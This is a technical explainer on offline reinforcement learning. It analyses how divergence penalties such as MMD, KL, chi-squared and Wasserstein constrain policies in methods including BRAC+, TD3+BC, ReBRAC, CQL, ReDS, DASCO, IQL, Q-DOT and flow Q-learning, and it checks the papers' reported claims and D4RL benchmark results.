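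For a policy that always takes one action x, the squared MMD is a constant minus twice the average similarity between x and β's actions. With the Gaussian kernel of width 1, that average is exp(−1/2) = 0.607 at 0 and (1 + exp(−2))/2 = 0.568 at +1. The unseen action 0 therefore has the smaller MMD, because being moderately similar to all the data gives a higher average than being identical to half of it. BEAR's much wider kernel also gives the unseen action a smaller MMD.

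The result depends on the kernel. MMD favours +1 with a Gaussian kernel narrower than about 0.91, and with a Laplacian kernel, exp(−|a − b|/σ), of any width, because the Laplacian falls steeply right next to each data point. Zhang and colleagues use a Laplacian kernel in their example, with two modes at −2 and 2, and report that MMD is lowest near 0. Exact calculation instead puts the minimum at the larger mode, 2. Their explanation therefore holds for wide Gaussian kernels such as BEAR's, but not for the Laplacian kernel they name.

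The penalty's preference for action 0 does not always do harm, because the policy also depends on the Q-function. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and a penalty on the squared MMD, the policy moves from 0 to +1 once the Q-value at +1 exceeds that at 0 by 0.077α. The preference is harmful if the Q-function overestimates action 0, an error that no data can correct. The penalty should then keep the policy away from 0, but instead it adds to the error's pull towards 0.

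### When the clone is a single Gaussian

The exact KL divergence rules out the unseen action completely. The two-peaked clone does nearly as well. It gives a difference of 42 between the two policies, so the error in the Q-function would have to exceed 42α before the policy at 0 became attractive. The bound in BRAC+ separates the two policies by a similar margin. With one code for each mode, it is 0.69 for the policy at +1, which is the true value, and about 51 for the policy at 0.

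This advantage disappears if the clone is a single Gaussian. The Gaussian that maximises the likelihood of the data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density is highest at 0, where β has no data. The KL divergence is therefore 0.5 lower at this unseen action than at +1. Wasserstein-2 and a wide-kernel MMD also wrongly penalise the unseen action less. As in the first section's example, how well KL keeps the policy near the data depends on how well the clone models β.

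A sharp boundary between the modes also has a drawback. A policy that starts near −1 has to cross the forbidden region to reach a better action at +1, but gradient training moves it in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of BRAC+ on random data to this problem. BRAC+ averaged 14.7 on that data, while CQL averaged 17.7.

None of this establishes that β has two modes at individual states in the medium-expert datasets. The medium and expert policies may run at different speeds and in different postures, so they may seldom visit the same state. Zhang and colleagues did not count the modes. Other research later studied how the behaviour in D4RL varies from state to state.

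### TD3+BC and ReBRAC: squared error with better networks

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, saw no fundamental reason to prefer one divergence over another and chose the simplest penalty they could. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, takes TD3 and changes the policy's objective to

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and π(s) the single action that the policy outputs. The only other change is to rescale the states. There is no cloned policy, kernel or discriminator.

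They also questioned where the gains of other methods came from. When they removed the implementation changes from CQL and a related method, Fisher-BRC, many scores dropped sharply. These changes included different network architectures, a period of pure imitation before training, and a constant bonus added to every reward.

In the two-mode example, the average squared error is 1 at the unseen action and 2 at +1, which matches the squared Wasserstein-2 distance at both actions. TD3+BC penalises this squared error, so it should do badly on medium-expert data if the two-mode problem decided the outcome there. Tarasov and colleagues tuned TD3+BC with the same protocol as their own ReBRAC, which keeps the squared-error penalty. The table gives averages over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

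| Data | BRAC+ | TD3+BC, tuned | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7 | 13.8 | 18.7 |
| Medium | 55.0 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| Medium-replay | 55.0 | 56.0 | 75.5 |
| Medium-expert | 97.6 | 95.8 | 106.6 |

On medium-expert data, TD3+BC scores within two points of BRAC+, even though TD3+BC's penalty is supposedly unsuitable. The comparison is rough, because Tarasov and colleagues used a later version of the datasets and ten seeds instead of three, but a gap as large as the one between KL and MMD in BRAC+ would still be visible.

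One possible reason is that the penalty is light. ReBRAC scales its Q-values to an average size of about 1, and its best weight for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data was 0.01. In the two-mode example, the policy would then move from the unseen action at 0 to +1 once the Q-value at +1 was higher by 0.01, or 1% of a typical Q-value. Such a light penalty offers little protection at 0 if the Q-function is wrong, so it works only with a critic that does not wildly overestimate unseen actions.

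Much of ReBRAC's design helps with that. Each of its networks has three hidden layers, where TD3+BC's have two, and its critic uses layer normalisation. On the simulated robots it trains on batches of 1,024 transitions instead of 256. In the ant mazes it raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, because the only reward comes at the goal, up to 1,000 steps away, and a factor of 0.99 would shrink a reward that distant to about 0.00004 of its value. It also penalises the critic, with a separate weight, but this contributes little (see the previous section).

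The ablations show what these changes are worth while the form of the penalty stays the same. The scores are averages over four seeds.

| Version | Simulated robots | Ant mazes | Robot hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| ReBRAC without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| ReBRAC without the extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

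In the ant mazes, nearly all of the gain comes from changes other than the form of the penalty. Removing any one of the normalisation, the extra layer or the higher discount factor undoes most of the gain, and without the higher discount factor the score is 21.0. No single change is enough by itself, however, since the best score from adding just one of them to TD3+BC was 44.1.

On the simulated robots, tuned TD3+BC scores 11% lower than ReBRAC. In BRAC's comparison, the worst divergence scored 5% to 20% lower than the best, depending on the robot. The choice of divergence could therefore matter about as much on these robots as all the changes Tarasov and colleagues made to TD3+BC. They never replaced the squared error with KL or MMD, so their ablations cannot directly measure the effect of that choice.

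A setting other than the penalty can easily cause a failure that looks like the penalty's fault. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, one of the two datasets on which MMD failed in BRAC+, ReBRAC scored 111.7. Without layer normalisation it scored 52.7, with a standard deviation of 53.9 across the four seeds, so some runs succeeded and others collapsed with the same penalty. TD3+BC has no layer normalisation and still scored 110.2 there. ReBRAC's larger batches may make the normalisation necessary, because adding only larger batches to TD3+BC cut its average score on the simulated robots to 14.4.

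## ReDS: datasets whose behaviour varies more in some states than in others

The penalties compared so far all have the same weight α in every state. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, argued that no single weight works well when the behaviour policy β is nearly deterministic in some states and highly variable in others. They call such data heteroskedastic, a statistical term for spread that changes from one region to another. In their driving example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when merging onto a highway some are quick and safe while others hesitate or merge dangerously. A learned policy should copy the drivers at the light, but only the best of them when merging. They proposed an algorithm for this, ReDS (reweighting distribution constraints to support), and the paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *ReDS* (2023).

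### Corridors and rooms

The main example is a maze on a 24 × 16 grid, with narrow corridors connecting wide rooms. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In the corridors, the behaviour policy β always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, it steps away from the exit 80% of the time and splits the remaining 20% among the other four actions, so the right action has about a 5% probability. The agent therefore has to copy the data in the corridors, where a wrong step hits a wall, but depart from it in the rooms.

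Singh and colleagues tested AWR (the weighted imitation method from the first section) and CQL (explained in the next part) at a range of penalty strengths, and neither reached the goal at any of them. The agents wandered around the rooms much as β does when the constraint was strong, and crashed more often in the corridors when it was weak. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts.

The lineworld argument applies here too, and so does its exception. Under an exact KL penalty, lowering α would loosen the constraint on the agent in the rooms but not in the corridors. Singh and colleagues make a similar concession for single-state problems, where they expect a well-chosen weight to be enough. Their maze is harder because the agent observes 50 random numbers per cell instead of its coordinates. These numbers are smoothed so that nearby cells look alike, so a network may carry values from a room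 into the adjoining corridor. The conflict between states depends on such approximation errors.

Small errors matter because the penalty's weight, α, has to be very low. When γ is 0.99, a step in the wrong direction makes the route two steps longer and lowers the value by at most 0.02. Under a KL penalty, the agent prefers an action with a probability of 5% to one with 80% only if its value is higher by more than α log 16, or 2.77α, so α has to be below about 0.007. If a network then gives an untested step in a corridor a probability of one in a thousand instead of zero, overestimating the step's value by 0.05 is enough to make the agent prefer it.

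### CQL as an implicit distribution constraint

CQL (conservative Q-learning), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the policy's objective alone and changes the critic's loss to

α ( E[ Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, b) ] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, b) − y)² ]

Here a comes from the policy π, b is the logged action and y is the usual target. The first term lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of the logged ones. For a Q-function stored as a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

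α ( π(a|s) − β(a|s) ) + β(a|s) ( Q(s, a) − y ) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = y − α ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

Actions that π takes more often than β lose value, and actions that it takes less often gain value. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the loss is α times

D(π, β) = Σ π(a|s) ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

which is the chi-squared divergence. Kumar and colleagues proved that maximising these adjusted values is equivalent to maximising the return in a model built from the dataset's transitions, minus αD at every step. CQL therefore acts as a value penalty with a different divergence. It needs no cloned policy, because the logged actions serve as samples from β.

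The chi-squared divergence, D, penalises rare actions much more heavily than KL does. For a policy that always takes an action with probability 0.1 under β, D is 9 and the KL divergence is 2.30. If the probability is 0.001, D is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.91. A policy that always takes the right action in one of the maze's rooms has a D of 19.

### Differential concentrability

Singh and colleagues measure how unevenly a policy departs from β by its differential concentrability:

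C(π) = E[ ( √(D(π, β)(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(π, β)(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )² ]

The states s₁ and s₂ are drawn independently from the states π visits, and μ(s) is the share of the dataset in state s. C(π) is twice the variance of √(D/μ) across the visited states. Suppose a policy visits 100 states equally often and the dataset covers them equally, so μ is 0.01 in each. If the policy matches β in half of the states and D is 19 in the other half, C is 950. If D is 19 in every state, C is 0, although the policy is further from β on average. Uneven coverage can also make C large, even when D is the same in every state.

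Their theorem concerns someone who wants a guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy's return is no more than ζ below that of β. It bounds the improvement over β by the largest value of h(α)/(1 − γ)² among the weights α that satisfy

c/(1 − γ)² · √(C(π_α)/n) − α/(1 − γ) · E[ D(π_α, β) ] ≤ ζ

Here π_α is the best policy under weight α, n is the dataset size, h is a decreasing function, and c depends on the desired confidence and the numbers of states and actions. The first term bounds the loss that sampling error could cause. The second is the least that π_α must gain on the dataset, since otherwise β, which incurs no penalty, would score higher. Singh and colleagues reason that a large C forces α up, which leaves little room for improvement.

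The theorem assumes bounded rewards, finitely many states and actions, and an exact solution of the penalised problem. Its condition on the weight limits the guarantee, not the actual loss, so a smaller weight could still work well in practice.

Two steps in the proof also fail. The first is the claim that αE[D] increases with α, which depends on applying a lemma about positive quantities to −D. With two equally frequent actions worth 0 and 1 in a single state, αD rises to 0.25 at α = 0.25 and then falls as 1/(16α), so a larger α need not satisfy the condition. The second is the use of C as a lower bound on the squared average of √(D/μ). In the 100-state example that squared average is 475, half of C. Singh and colleagues prove the inequality only for sums. For averages over N equally visited states, it gives a bound of C/(2(N − 1)), which is negligible for large N. The theorem is therefore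 a plausible account of how uneven data could hurt, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

### Penalising a mixture instead of the policy

ReDS starts from the idea of comparing π with a reweighted version of β. Some reweighting matches any policy that stays within the support, so such a policy need not pay a penalty. No reweighting can give probability to an action that β never takes. Fitting the reweighted β directly would carry the errors of a cloned policy into the Q-values, so Singh and colleagues changed which actions CQL pushes down. Half of the downward pressure stays on the policy's actions, and the other half goes to those of an extra policy

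ρ(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(−A(s, a)/τ)

The advantage A is the action's Q-value minus the average value of the state. Training ρ works as in AWR with the sign reversed, by imitating the logged actions with more weight on the worse ones. So ρ collects bad actions that are common in the data, such as the step away from the exit. The adjusted Q-values become

Q(s, a) = y − α ( (π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / 2β(a|s) − 1 )

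This is the CQL formula with π replaced by an equal mixture of π and ρ. The policy π can avoid a bad action that is common in the dataset, as long as ρ assigns probability to it instead.

The first section's example shows how much this relaxes the constraint. In that example, β takes action 0, worth 0, with probability 0.9 and action 1, worth 1, with probability 0.1. Ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness, the policy stops changing when both actions have the same adjusted value. Under CQL, action 1 then has probability 0.1 + 0.09/α, capped at 1. Under ReDS, with ρ always taking action 0, it has probability 0.2 + 0.18/α, twice as much.

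| Weight α | Probability of action 1, CQL | Probability of action 1, ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.225 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods give the untested action 1.1 a probability of zero. As α grows, the mixture approaches β, and the policy can then give no action more than twice its probability under β. The relaxed divergences in BRAC set the same limit when the tolerance is 1. The equal mixture is arbitrary, and if π made up only a tenth of it, the limit would be ten times β. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes an ideal support constraint as imposing nothing further inside the support, whereas ReDS keeps a weaker penalty there.

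The temperature τ complicates comparisons with CQL. When τ is very large, ρ matches β, and ReDS reduces to CQL with half the penalty weight. Some of ReDS's benefit at a given α could therefore come from the smaller penalty. In the example, halving α from 1 to 0.5 raises CQL's probability of action 1 to 0.28, about halfway to ReDS's 0.38. On Atari games, Singh and colleagues found that a τ of 5 worked better than 2 or 7, which weakly suggests that the reweighting also contributes.

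### DASCO's second generator

*Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces DASCO, which reaches the same limit in a different way. DASCO builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data while a generator learns to fool it. If the policy is the only generator, its two objectives conflict, because fooling the discriminator means reproducing the bad actions in the data and maximising the return means avoiding them. DASCO therefore adds a second generator that is not trained to maximise the return, and the discriminator compares the real data with an equal mixture of the two generators' outputs.

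The mixture can match β exactly whenever π ≤ 2β, because the second generator can supply the remainder, 2β − π. The best policy under this limit gives the most valuable action twice its probability in the data, then does the same for the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. In an example with two equally common actions worth 1.3 and 0.7, a policy trained as the only generator takes the better one 75% of the time and averages 1.15. With the second generator, the policy always takes the better one. But in a room of the maze, the probability of the right action could rise only from about 5% to 10%. The limit is softer in training, because the policy trades off the discriminator's score against the Q-value.

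DASCO also multiplies each Q-value in the policy's objective by the discriminator's score for that action, divided by its score for the logged action, so that actions that look unlike the data count for less. Without this weighting, DASCO scored 0 on both of D4RL's large ant-maze datasets, down from 64.4 and 74.1. Removing the second generator lowered scores less, from 54.3 to 45.1 and from 63.9 to 55.0 on two other large-maze datasets. Much of DASCO's success may therefore come from discouraging unfamiliar actions, which a distribution constraint also does.

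### Results on uneven data

To test on uneven data, Singh and colleagues took D4RL's medium and large ant mazes and disturbed the controller's actions by an amount that depended on the robot's position. The disturbance is mainly random in the "noisy" datasets, while the "biased" datasets add a systematic offset whose direction also varies with position.

Estimating C(π) requires the density of states in the data, which is difficult in a continuous problem. As a substitute, Singh and colleagues trained a policy with CQL and computed the standard deviation of D across the dataset's states:

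| Data | Standard deviation of D | Maximum of D |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 18 | 253 |
| Biased | 9 | 31 |
| D4RL, diverse goals | 2 | 11 |
| D4RL, chosen goals | 2 | 13 |

They don't report averages of D. If D is larger everywhere in the new data, its standard deviation is probably larger too, even if the relative variation between states is the same.

The next table shows the scores. IQL (implicit Q-learning) trains its policy by weighted imitation of logged actions only. The last two columns come from Vuong and colleagues, who used datasets with the same names and descriptions.

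| Dataset | ReDS | CQL | IQL | BEAR | DASCO | CQL in the DASCO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 73 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 86.3 | 55.7 |
| Medium, biased | 74 | 73 | 48 | 0 | 90.2 | 66.7 |
| Large, noisy | 53 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Large, biased | 45 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 63.9 | 61.7 |

ReDS beats CQL by 18 and 11 points on the noisy datasets, where D varies most. On the two biased datasets, it leads by 1 point on one and trails by 5 on the other. The pattern fits the argument, but the scores average only three seeds, and Singh and colleagues used the true score to pick the best checkpoint of each run. They also chose ReDS's temperature from four values, while CQL kept its settings from D4RL. CQL's scores differ by up to 12 points between the two papers. If both papers used the same datasets, that difference is larger than the gap between ReDS and CQL on three of the four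 datasets.

BEAR's zero scores are weak evidence against its constraint. Singh and colleagues write that they reused each method's settings from D4RL, a practice that Wu and colleagues had warned against in the BRAC paper. The ReDS appendix does report a search over BEAR's kernels and kernel widths, so a poor kernel is probably not the cause, but the MMD threshold or the learning rate may be. More importantly, BEAR had already failed on D4RL's original data for these mazes.

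Robot-arm tasks with camera images fit the argument better. In their data, scripted controllers grasp objects fairly consistently but usually carry them to the wrong place. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Standard deviation of D | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

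The gain grows with the standard deviation of D. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games, using data from a good, fairly predictable agent early in each game and a worse, more random one later.

Besides being uneven, these datasets have states where β varies and its most common action is also wrong, in the maze's rooms and in the placing phase of the robot-arm tasks. A distribution constraint would do badly in such states even if all states were alike. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a performance bound under what it calls density constraints, and the bound depends on the overall quality of β. Separating the effect of unevenness from that of wrong actions would require a dataset with equally strong noise or bias in every state, which Singh and colleagues did not include.

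### Whether D4RL is too even to show a difference

Singh and colleagues suggest that distribution constraints do well on D4RL because its data are not heteroskedastic. Wu and colleagues had conjectured a simpler explanation, that the actions vary little within any one state. Singh and colleagues base their view on D4RL's policies coming from algorithms such as SAC, which they describe as holding the entropy equal in every state. But SAC in its usual form only sets a target for the average entropy over states, so its policies can be more random in some states than in others.

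The measurements do not settle the matter either, because the only D4RL tasks they cover are the ant mazes. BEAR and BRAC produced their conflicting results on the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots.

If unevenness were the reason to relax a distribution constraint, relaxing it should gain little on even data. Singh and colleagues do say that ReDS neither helps nor hurts on D4RL, but their own totals over six robot datasets are 550.3 for ReDS and 523.5 for CQL:

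| Dataset | CQL | ReDS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 45.5 | 52.3 | +6.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 95.0 | 101.5 | +6.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 77.2 | 85.0 | +7.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.6 | 89.5 | −2.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.4 | 110.0 | +4.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.8 | 112.0 | +3.2 |

The difference is 5% overall, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the medium-replay data. Those data come from an agent that changed as it trained, so the behaviour in them may well vary more in some states than in others. In that case, behaviour in D4RL varies less uniformly across states than Singh and colleagues suppose.

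Differences in implementation could also explain a gap of this size. The CQL scores are identical in the ReDS and DASCO papers, which suggests both took them from earlier work instead of rerunning CQL. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL significantly by changing only the number of sampled actions, the policy's learning rate and the activation function. Removing the tanh that keeps the policy's actions within range lowered CQL's performance by 17%.

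DASCO's results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. It beats CQL by an average of 15.1 points on the four noisy and biased datasets, and by 14.9 on D4RL's original data for the same medium and large mazes. Its lead over IQL grows from 11.8 points on the original data to 30.6 on the noisy and biased datasets, so the support for the explanation depends on which distribution constraint DASCO is compared with. DASCO also differs from both methods in more than its constraint, since it has a discriminator and weights the Q-values.

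Another possible solution to the corridor-and-room problem is to keep a distribution constraint but vary its weight by state. The agent could then copy β in the corridors, where the penalty is heavy, and depart from it in the rooms, where the penalty is light. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) does this by replacing CQL's single global coefficient with one for each state. It adjusts these coefficients during training to keep action probabilities above each state's own threshold.

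## Q-DOT and flow Q-learning: the Wasserstein distance without a discriminator

ReDS and DASCO loosen the constraint on actions in the data. In their exact form, both still forbid all untested actions equally, whether they are close to the logged actions or far from them. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes these cases, but BRAC needed a discriminator to estimate it, and the resulting penalty did not perform best on any of the four robots. Since 2025, several algorithms have computed or bounded the distance without a discriminator.

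### What the Wasserstein distance assumes about value errors

The Wasserstein distance stays finite outside the support of the data and grows with distance from the data, so a policy that has moved away from the data still receives a gradient back towards it. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot arm whose dataset contains moves of 4 cm and 5 cm forward. If both are equally common, a policy that always moves 4.5 cm forward has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.5 from the behaviour policy β, while one that always moves 1 cm backwards has a distance of 5.5.

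The mild penalty on 4.5 cm makes sense if the Q-function's error changes gradually from one action to the next. In a fixed state, let e(a) be the estimated value of action a minus its true value, and suppose that the slope of e never exceeds L. The dual form of Wasserstein-1 from the first section then gives

E[ e(a) ] ≤ E[ e(b) ] + L · W₁(π, β)

with a drawn from π and b from β. The average overestimate under π can exceed the average under β by at most L times the distance, so a penalty with α ≥ L cancels the excess. For the KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality gives a similar bound in which the last term is M · √(2 KL(π, β)), where M is the largest absolute error. So the KL bound needs errors of limited size, and the Wasserstein bound needs smooth ones.

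Requiring smoothness is restrictive in robotics. Zhu and colleagues describe a two-fingered gripper that tolerates a small position error in one direction but misses the block if an error of the same size occurs perpendicular to that direction. Euclidean distance is the same for both errors unless the designer weights one direction more heavily.

### Moving logged actions with a convex function

Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, proposed Q-DOT (Q-learning regularised by direct optimal transport modelling), which learns a map that moves each logged action to a better one. The average squared length of these moves is easy to compute, but it can exceed the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared move that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose β takes actions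 −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the map swaps them. Every action moves a distance of 2, so the average squared move is 4, but the distribution has not changed, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.

Brenier's theorem, from 1991, identifies the maps that waste no movement. If β has a density and both distributions have finite variance, exactly one map turns β into the other distribution at the lowest average squared distance, and it is the gradient of a convex function ψ. Conversely, the gradient of any convex ψ is the cheapest map from β to whatever distribution it produces. With one action dimension, such a gradient never decreases, so it can shift, stretch or squeeze the actions but cannot swap them. The distance is then a plain average over logged actions:

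W₂²(π, β) = E[ |a − ∇ψ(s, a)|² ], with a drawn from β

Here ∇ψ is the gradient with respect to the action only.

Q-DOT represents ψ with an input-convex neural network. Such a network has non-negative weights between its hidden layers, and its activation functions are convex and never decrease, which together make the output convex in the input. Training maximises

E[ Q(s, ∇ψ(s, a)) − α |a − ∇ψ(s, a)|² ]

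over the logged pairs (s, a). The penalty averages to the exact squared distance at every stage of training, whereas a discriminator gives the right value only once it has caught up with the policy. Like CQL, Q-DOT also needs no cloned policy.

The squared distance only weakly penalises small moves away from the data. Moving an action by a small distance d adds αd² to the penalty, while the gain in Q is proportional to d. If Q has slope g around a logged action, the best move has length g/(2α). The action therefore moves whenever the slope is nonzero, whereas a Wasserstein-1 penalty can leave it unchanged.

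Convexity may matter less than this derivation suggests. Suppose the map could take any form. The best destination x for a logged action a maximises Q(x) − α|x − a|², which equals

Q(x) − α|x|² + 2α a·x − α|a|²

The last term does not depend on x. For each x, the other three terms are linear in a, so their maximum over x is a convex function of a. The gradient of that maximum is 2α times the best x, so the best unrestricted map is already the gradient of a convex function. Enforcing convexity keeps the penalty exact before training has finished, but an ordinary network would have the same optimum. Omura and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of network.

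### IQL: values from logged actions only

Q-DOT takes its critic from IQL. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it so that training the critic never requires the value of an action outside the dataset. The target contains a separately learned state value V instead of the value of the policy's next action:

y = r + γ V(s′)

V has to reflect the good actions in a state rather than the average one. IQL therefore fits V(s) to an expectile of the values Q(s, a) of logged actions. It does this by asymmetric regression, which gives a squared error weight τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. In the first section's example, β takes an action with value 0 with probability 0.9 and an action with value 1 with probability 0.1. V is then 0.10 at τ = 0.5 (the plain average), 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.50 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at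 τ = 0.99. The untested action 1.1, with its false value of 2, does not affect V because the regression uses only logged actions.

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the actions that β takes, which is what a perfect support constraint would give. At the settings that IQL and Q-DOT use, τ = 0.9 in the ant mazes and 0.7 elsewhere, V still depends heavily on how often β takes a good action. V is a separate network because asymmetric regression on the targets would also favour lucky transitions, so an action that once led to a good state by chance would look reliably good.

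IQL then trains its policy by weighted imitation, with the same implicit KL constraint as AWR. The weights are exp(η(Q − V)), where η replaces 1/α. The policy never influences the critic, so the overestimated actions it picks never enter the critic's targets. Q-DOT keeps this advantage. Its map can still move actions towards a false peak of the Q-function, but bootstrapping does not spread that error to other states.

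The map takes a logged action as input, which the agent doesn't have in a new state. Q-DOT therefore trains a final policy to imitate the moved actions, using the same kind of weights as IQL. When α is very large, the map leaves the actions unchanged and Q-DOT reduces to IQL. Otherwise, it combines an explicit Wasserstein penalty with IQL's implicit KL constraint.

### Results with and without a discriminator

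Omura and colleagues built an adversarial Wasserstein baseline from BRAC's discriminator and gradient penalty. They used IQL's critic because BRAC's critic training failed on D4RL. The table shows total normalised scores.

| Tasks | Datasets | Q-DOT | Adversarial Wasserstein | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 9 | 712.4 | 480.1 | 692.4 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 382.0 | 243.3 | 378.0 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 178.3 | 50.4 | 159.8 |

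(The baseline's nine listed scores on the simulated robots sum to 484.4, slightly more than the printed total.)

Q-DOT and the baseline share a critic, a network size and a set of tasks, so the large gap between them is strong evidence that the way of computing the distance matters. About 70% of the gap on the simulated robots comes from the three medium-expert datasets, where the baseline totals 132.7, plain cloning 215.2 and Q-DOT 293.0. With a large enough weight, a working penalty should do about as well as cloning, but Omura and colleagues tried weights of up to 400 and still got poor results. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the baseline penalises Wasserstein-1 instead of squared Wasserstein-2 and trains its policy directly on the Q-function, without weighted imitation.

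The same table is weak evidence for the Wasserstein distance over KL. IQL is the closest the table has to a KL baseline, but Q-DOT includes IQL's KL constraint, so the comparison tests adding a Wasserstein-penalised move to IQL rather than replacing KL with Wasserstein. Omura and colleagues also copied the IQL scores from the original paper instead of rerunning IQL, but tuned Q-DOT over 24 combinations of α and η.

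Q-DOT's leads over IQL are also mostly small relative to the standard errors. If the errors on different datasets are independent, the standard errors of Q-DOT's three totals are about 14, 9 and 6 points, and its leads are 20.0, 4.0 and 18.5. Only the kitchen lead is much larger than the standard error, and it depends on one dataset, where Q-DOT scores 71.3 and IQL 46.3. On another kitchen dataset, Q-DOT is 8 points behind.

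Moving actions seems to help when the trained map moves those from low-return episodes further than those from high-return ones. The map did this on Hopper and Walker2d. The pattern was weaker on HalfCheetah, where Q-DOT's scores are all within 3 points of IQL's.

A controlled test would keep Q-DOT's critic and final imitation step but penalise the moves by KL divergence. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares the two penalties more directly in language-model alignment, where actions are words and a distance can reflect similarity of meaning. The Wasserstein penalty consistently outperformed KL. It was also more lenient, rising about 0.58 times as fast as the KL penalty when each was at its best weight.

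### The squared error of TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu had in effect already used an exact Wasserstein penalty without a discriminator in TD3+BC. Its policy is deterministic and puts all its probability on one action, π(s). Only one transport plan is then possible, in which every action of β moves to π(s), so there is nothing to minimise over:

W₂²(π, β) = E[ |π(s) − a|² ], with a drawn from β

This is TD3+BC's squared error, averaged over the logged actions. It equals |π(s) − m(s)|² plus the variance of β, where m(s) is the mean logged action in state s. The variance does not depend on the policy, so the penalty only pulls π(s) towards m(s), even if β never takes that action. This caused the failure in the two-mode example.

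Omura and colleagues note the identity and take TD3+BC's success as a sign that similarity between actions is useful. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, instead list TD3+BC among the methods with a KL penalty. Both descriptions are defensible. For a Gaussian policy with mean π(s) and fixed variance σ²,

KL(β, π) = E[ |π(s) − a|² ] / (2σ²) + constant

so the same squared error is also a KL divergence, with the arguments in the opposite order from the one BRAC penalises. The good results of TD3+BC and ReBRAC therefore cannot favour either distance over the other.

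### Flow policies

A flow policy turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps. Like the autoencoder in BRAC+, it can reproduce data with several modes. Park and colleagues train one by flow matching. Each training example consists of a state s, a logged action a, a noise vector z from a standard normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1. A network learns to predict the direction a − z from s, t and the point (1 − t)z + ta on the line from z to a. To produce an action, the policy starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted directions to t = 1 in ten steps.

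In the two-mode example, where β takes −1 and +1 equally often, a perfectly trained flow sends negative noise to −1 and positive noise to +1.

Improving on the clone is harder. Raising the Q-value of a flow's actions requires gradients through all ten steps, which is expensive and often unstable. Flow Q-learning (FQL) leaves the flow as a clone and trains a second network, μ(s, z), that turns noise into an action in a single step. *Flow Q-Learning* calls this distillation. If F(s, z) is the flow's action for the same noise, μ minimises

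E[ −Q(s, μ(s, z)) + α |μ(s, z) − F(s, z)|² ]

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this separates imitation from improvement, whereas some earlier methods put the Q-function into the flow's training target. Only μ acts in the environment. Its actions also enter the critic's targets, so FQL can still bootstrap errors, a problem Q-DOT avoids.

### Why the distillation loss bounds the distance

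The noise vector z pairs each action of the one-step policy with an action of the flow. This pairing is a valid transport plan between the two distributions, but not necessarily the cheapest. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the minimum over all plans, so

E[ |μ(s, z) − F(s, z)|² ] ≥ W₂²(π, π_F)

where π and π_F are the action distributions of the one-step policy and the flow. The two sides can differ widely. In the two-mode example, a policy that sends negative noise to +1 and positive noise to −1 has the same distribution as the flow, yet its loss is 4.

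However, the two sides are equal at the optimum if μ is flexible enough. For each noise vector z, μ then picks the action x that maximises Q(s, x) − α|x − F(s, z)|², which is Q-DOT's problem with a flow sample in place of a logged action. The solution is again the gradient of a convex function, so it is the optimal transport map. Q-DOT and FQL therefore apply the same penalty, but Q-DOT moves the logged actions, while FQL moves samples from a clone and inherits the clone's errors.

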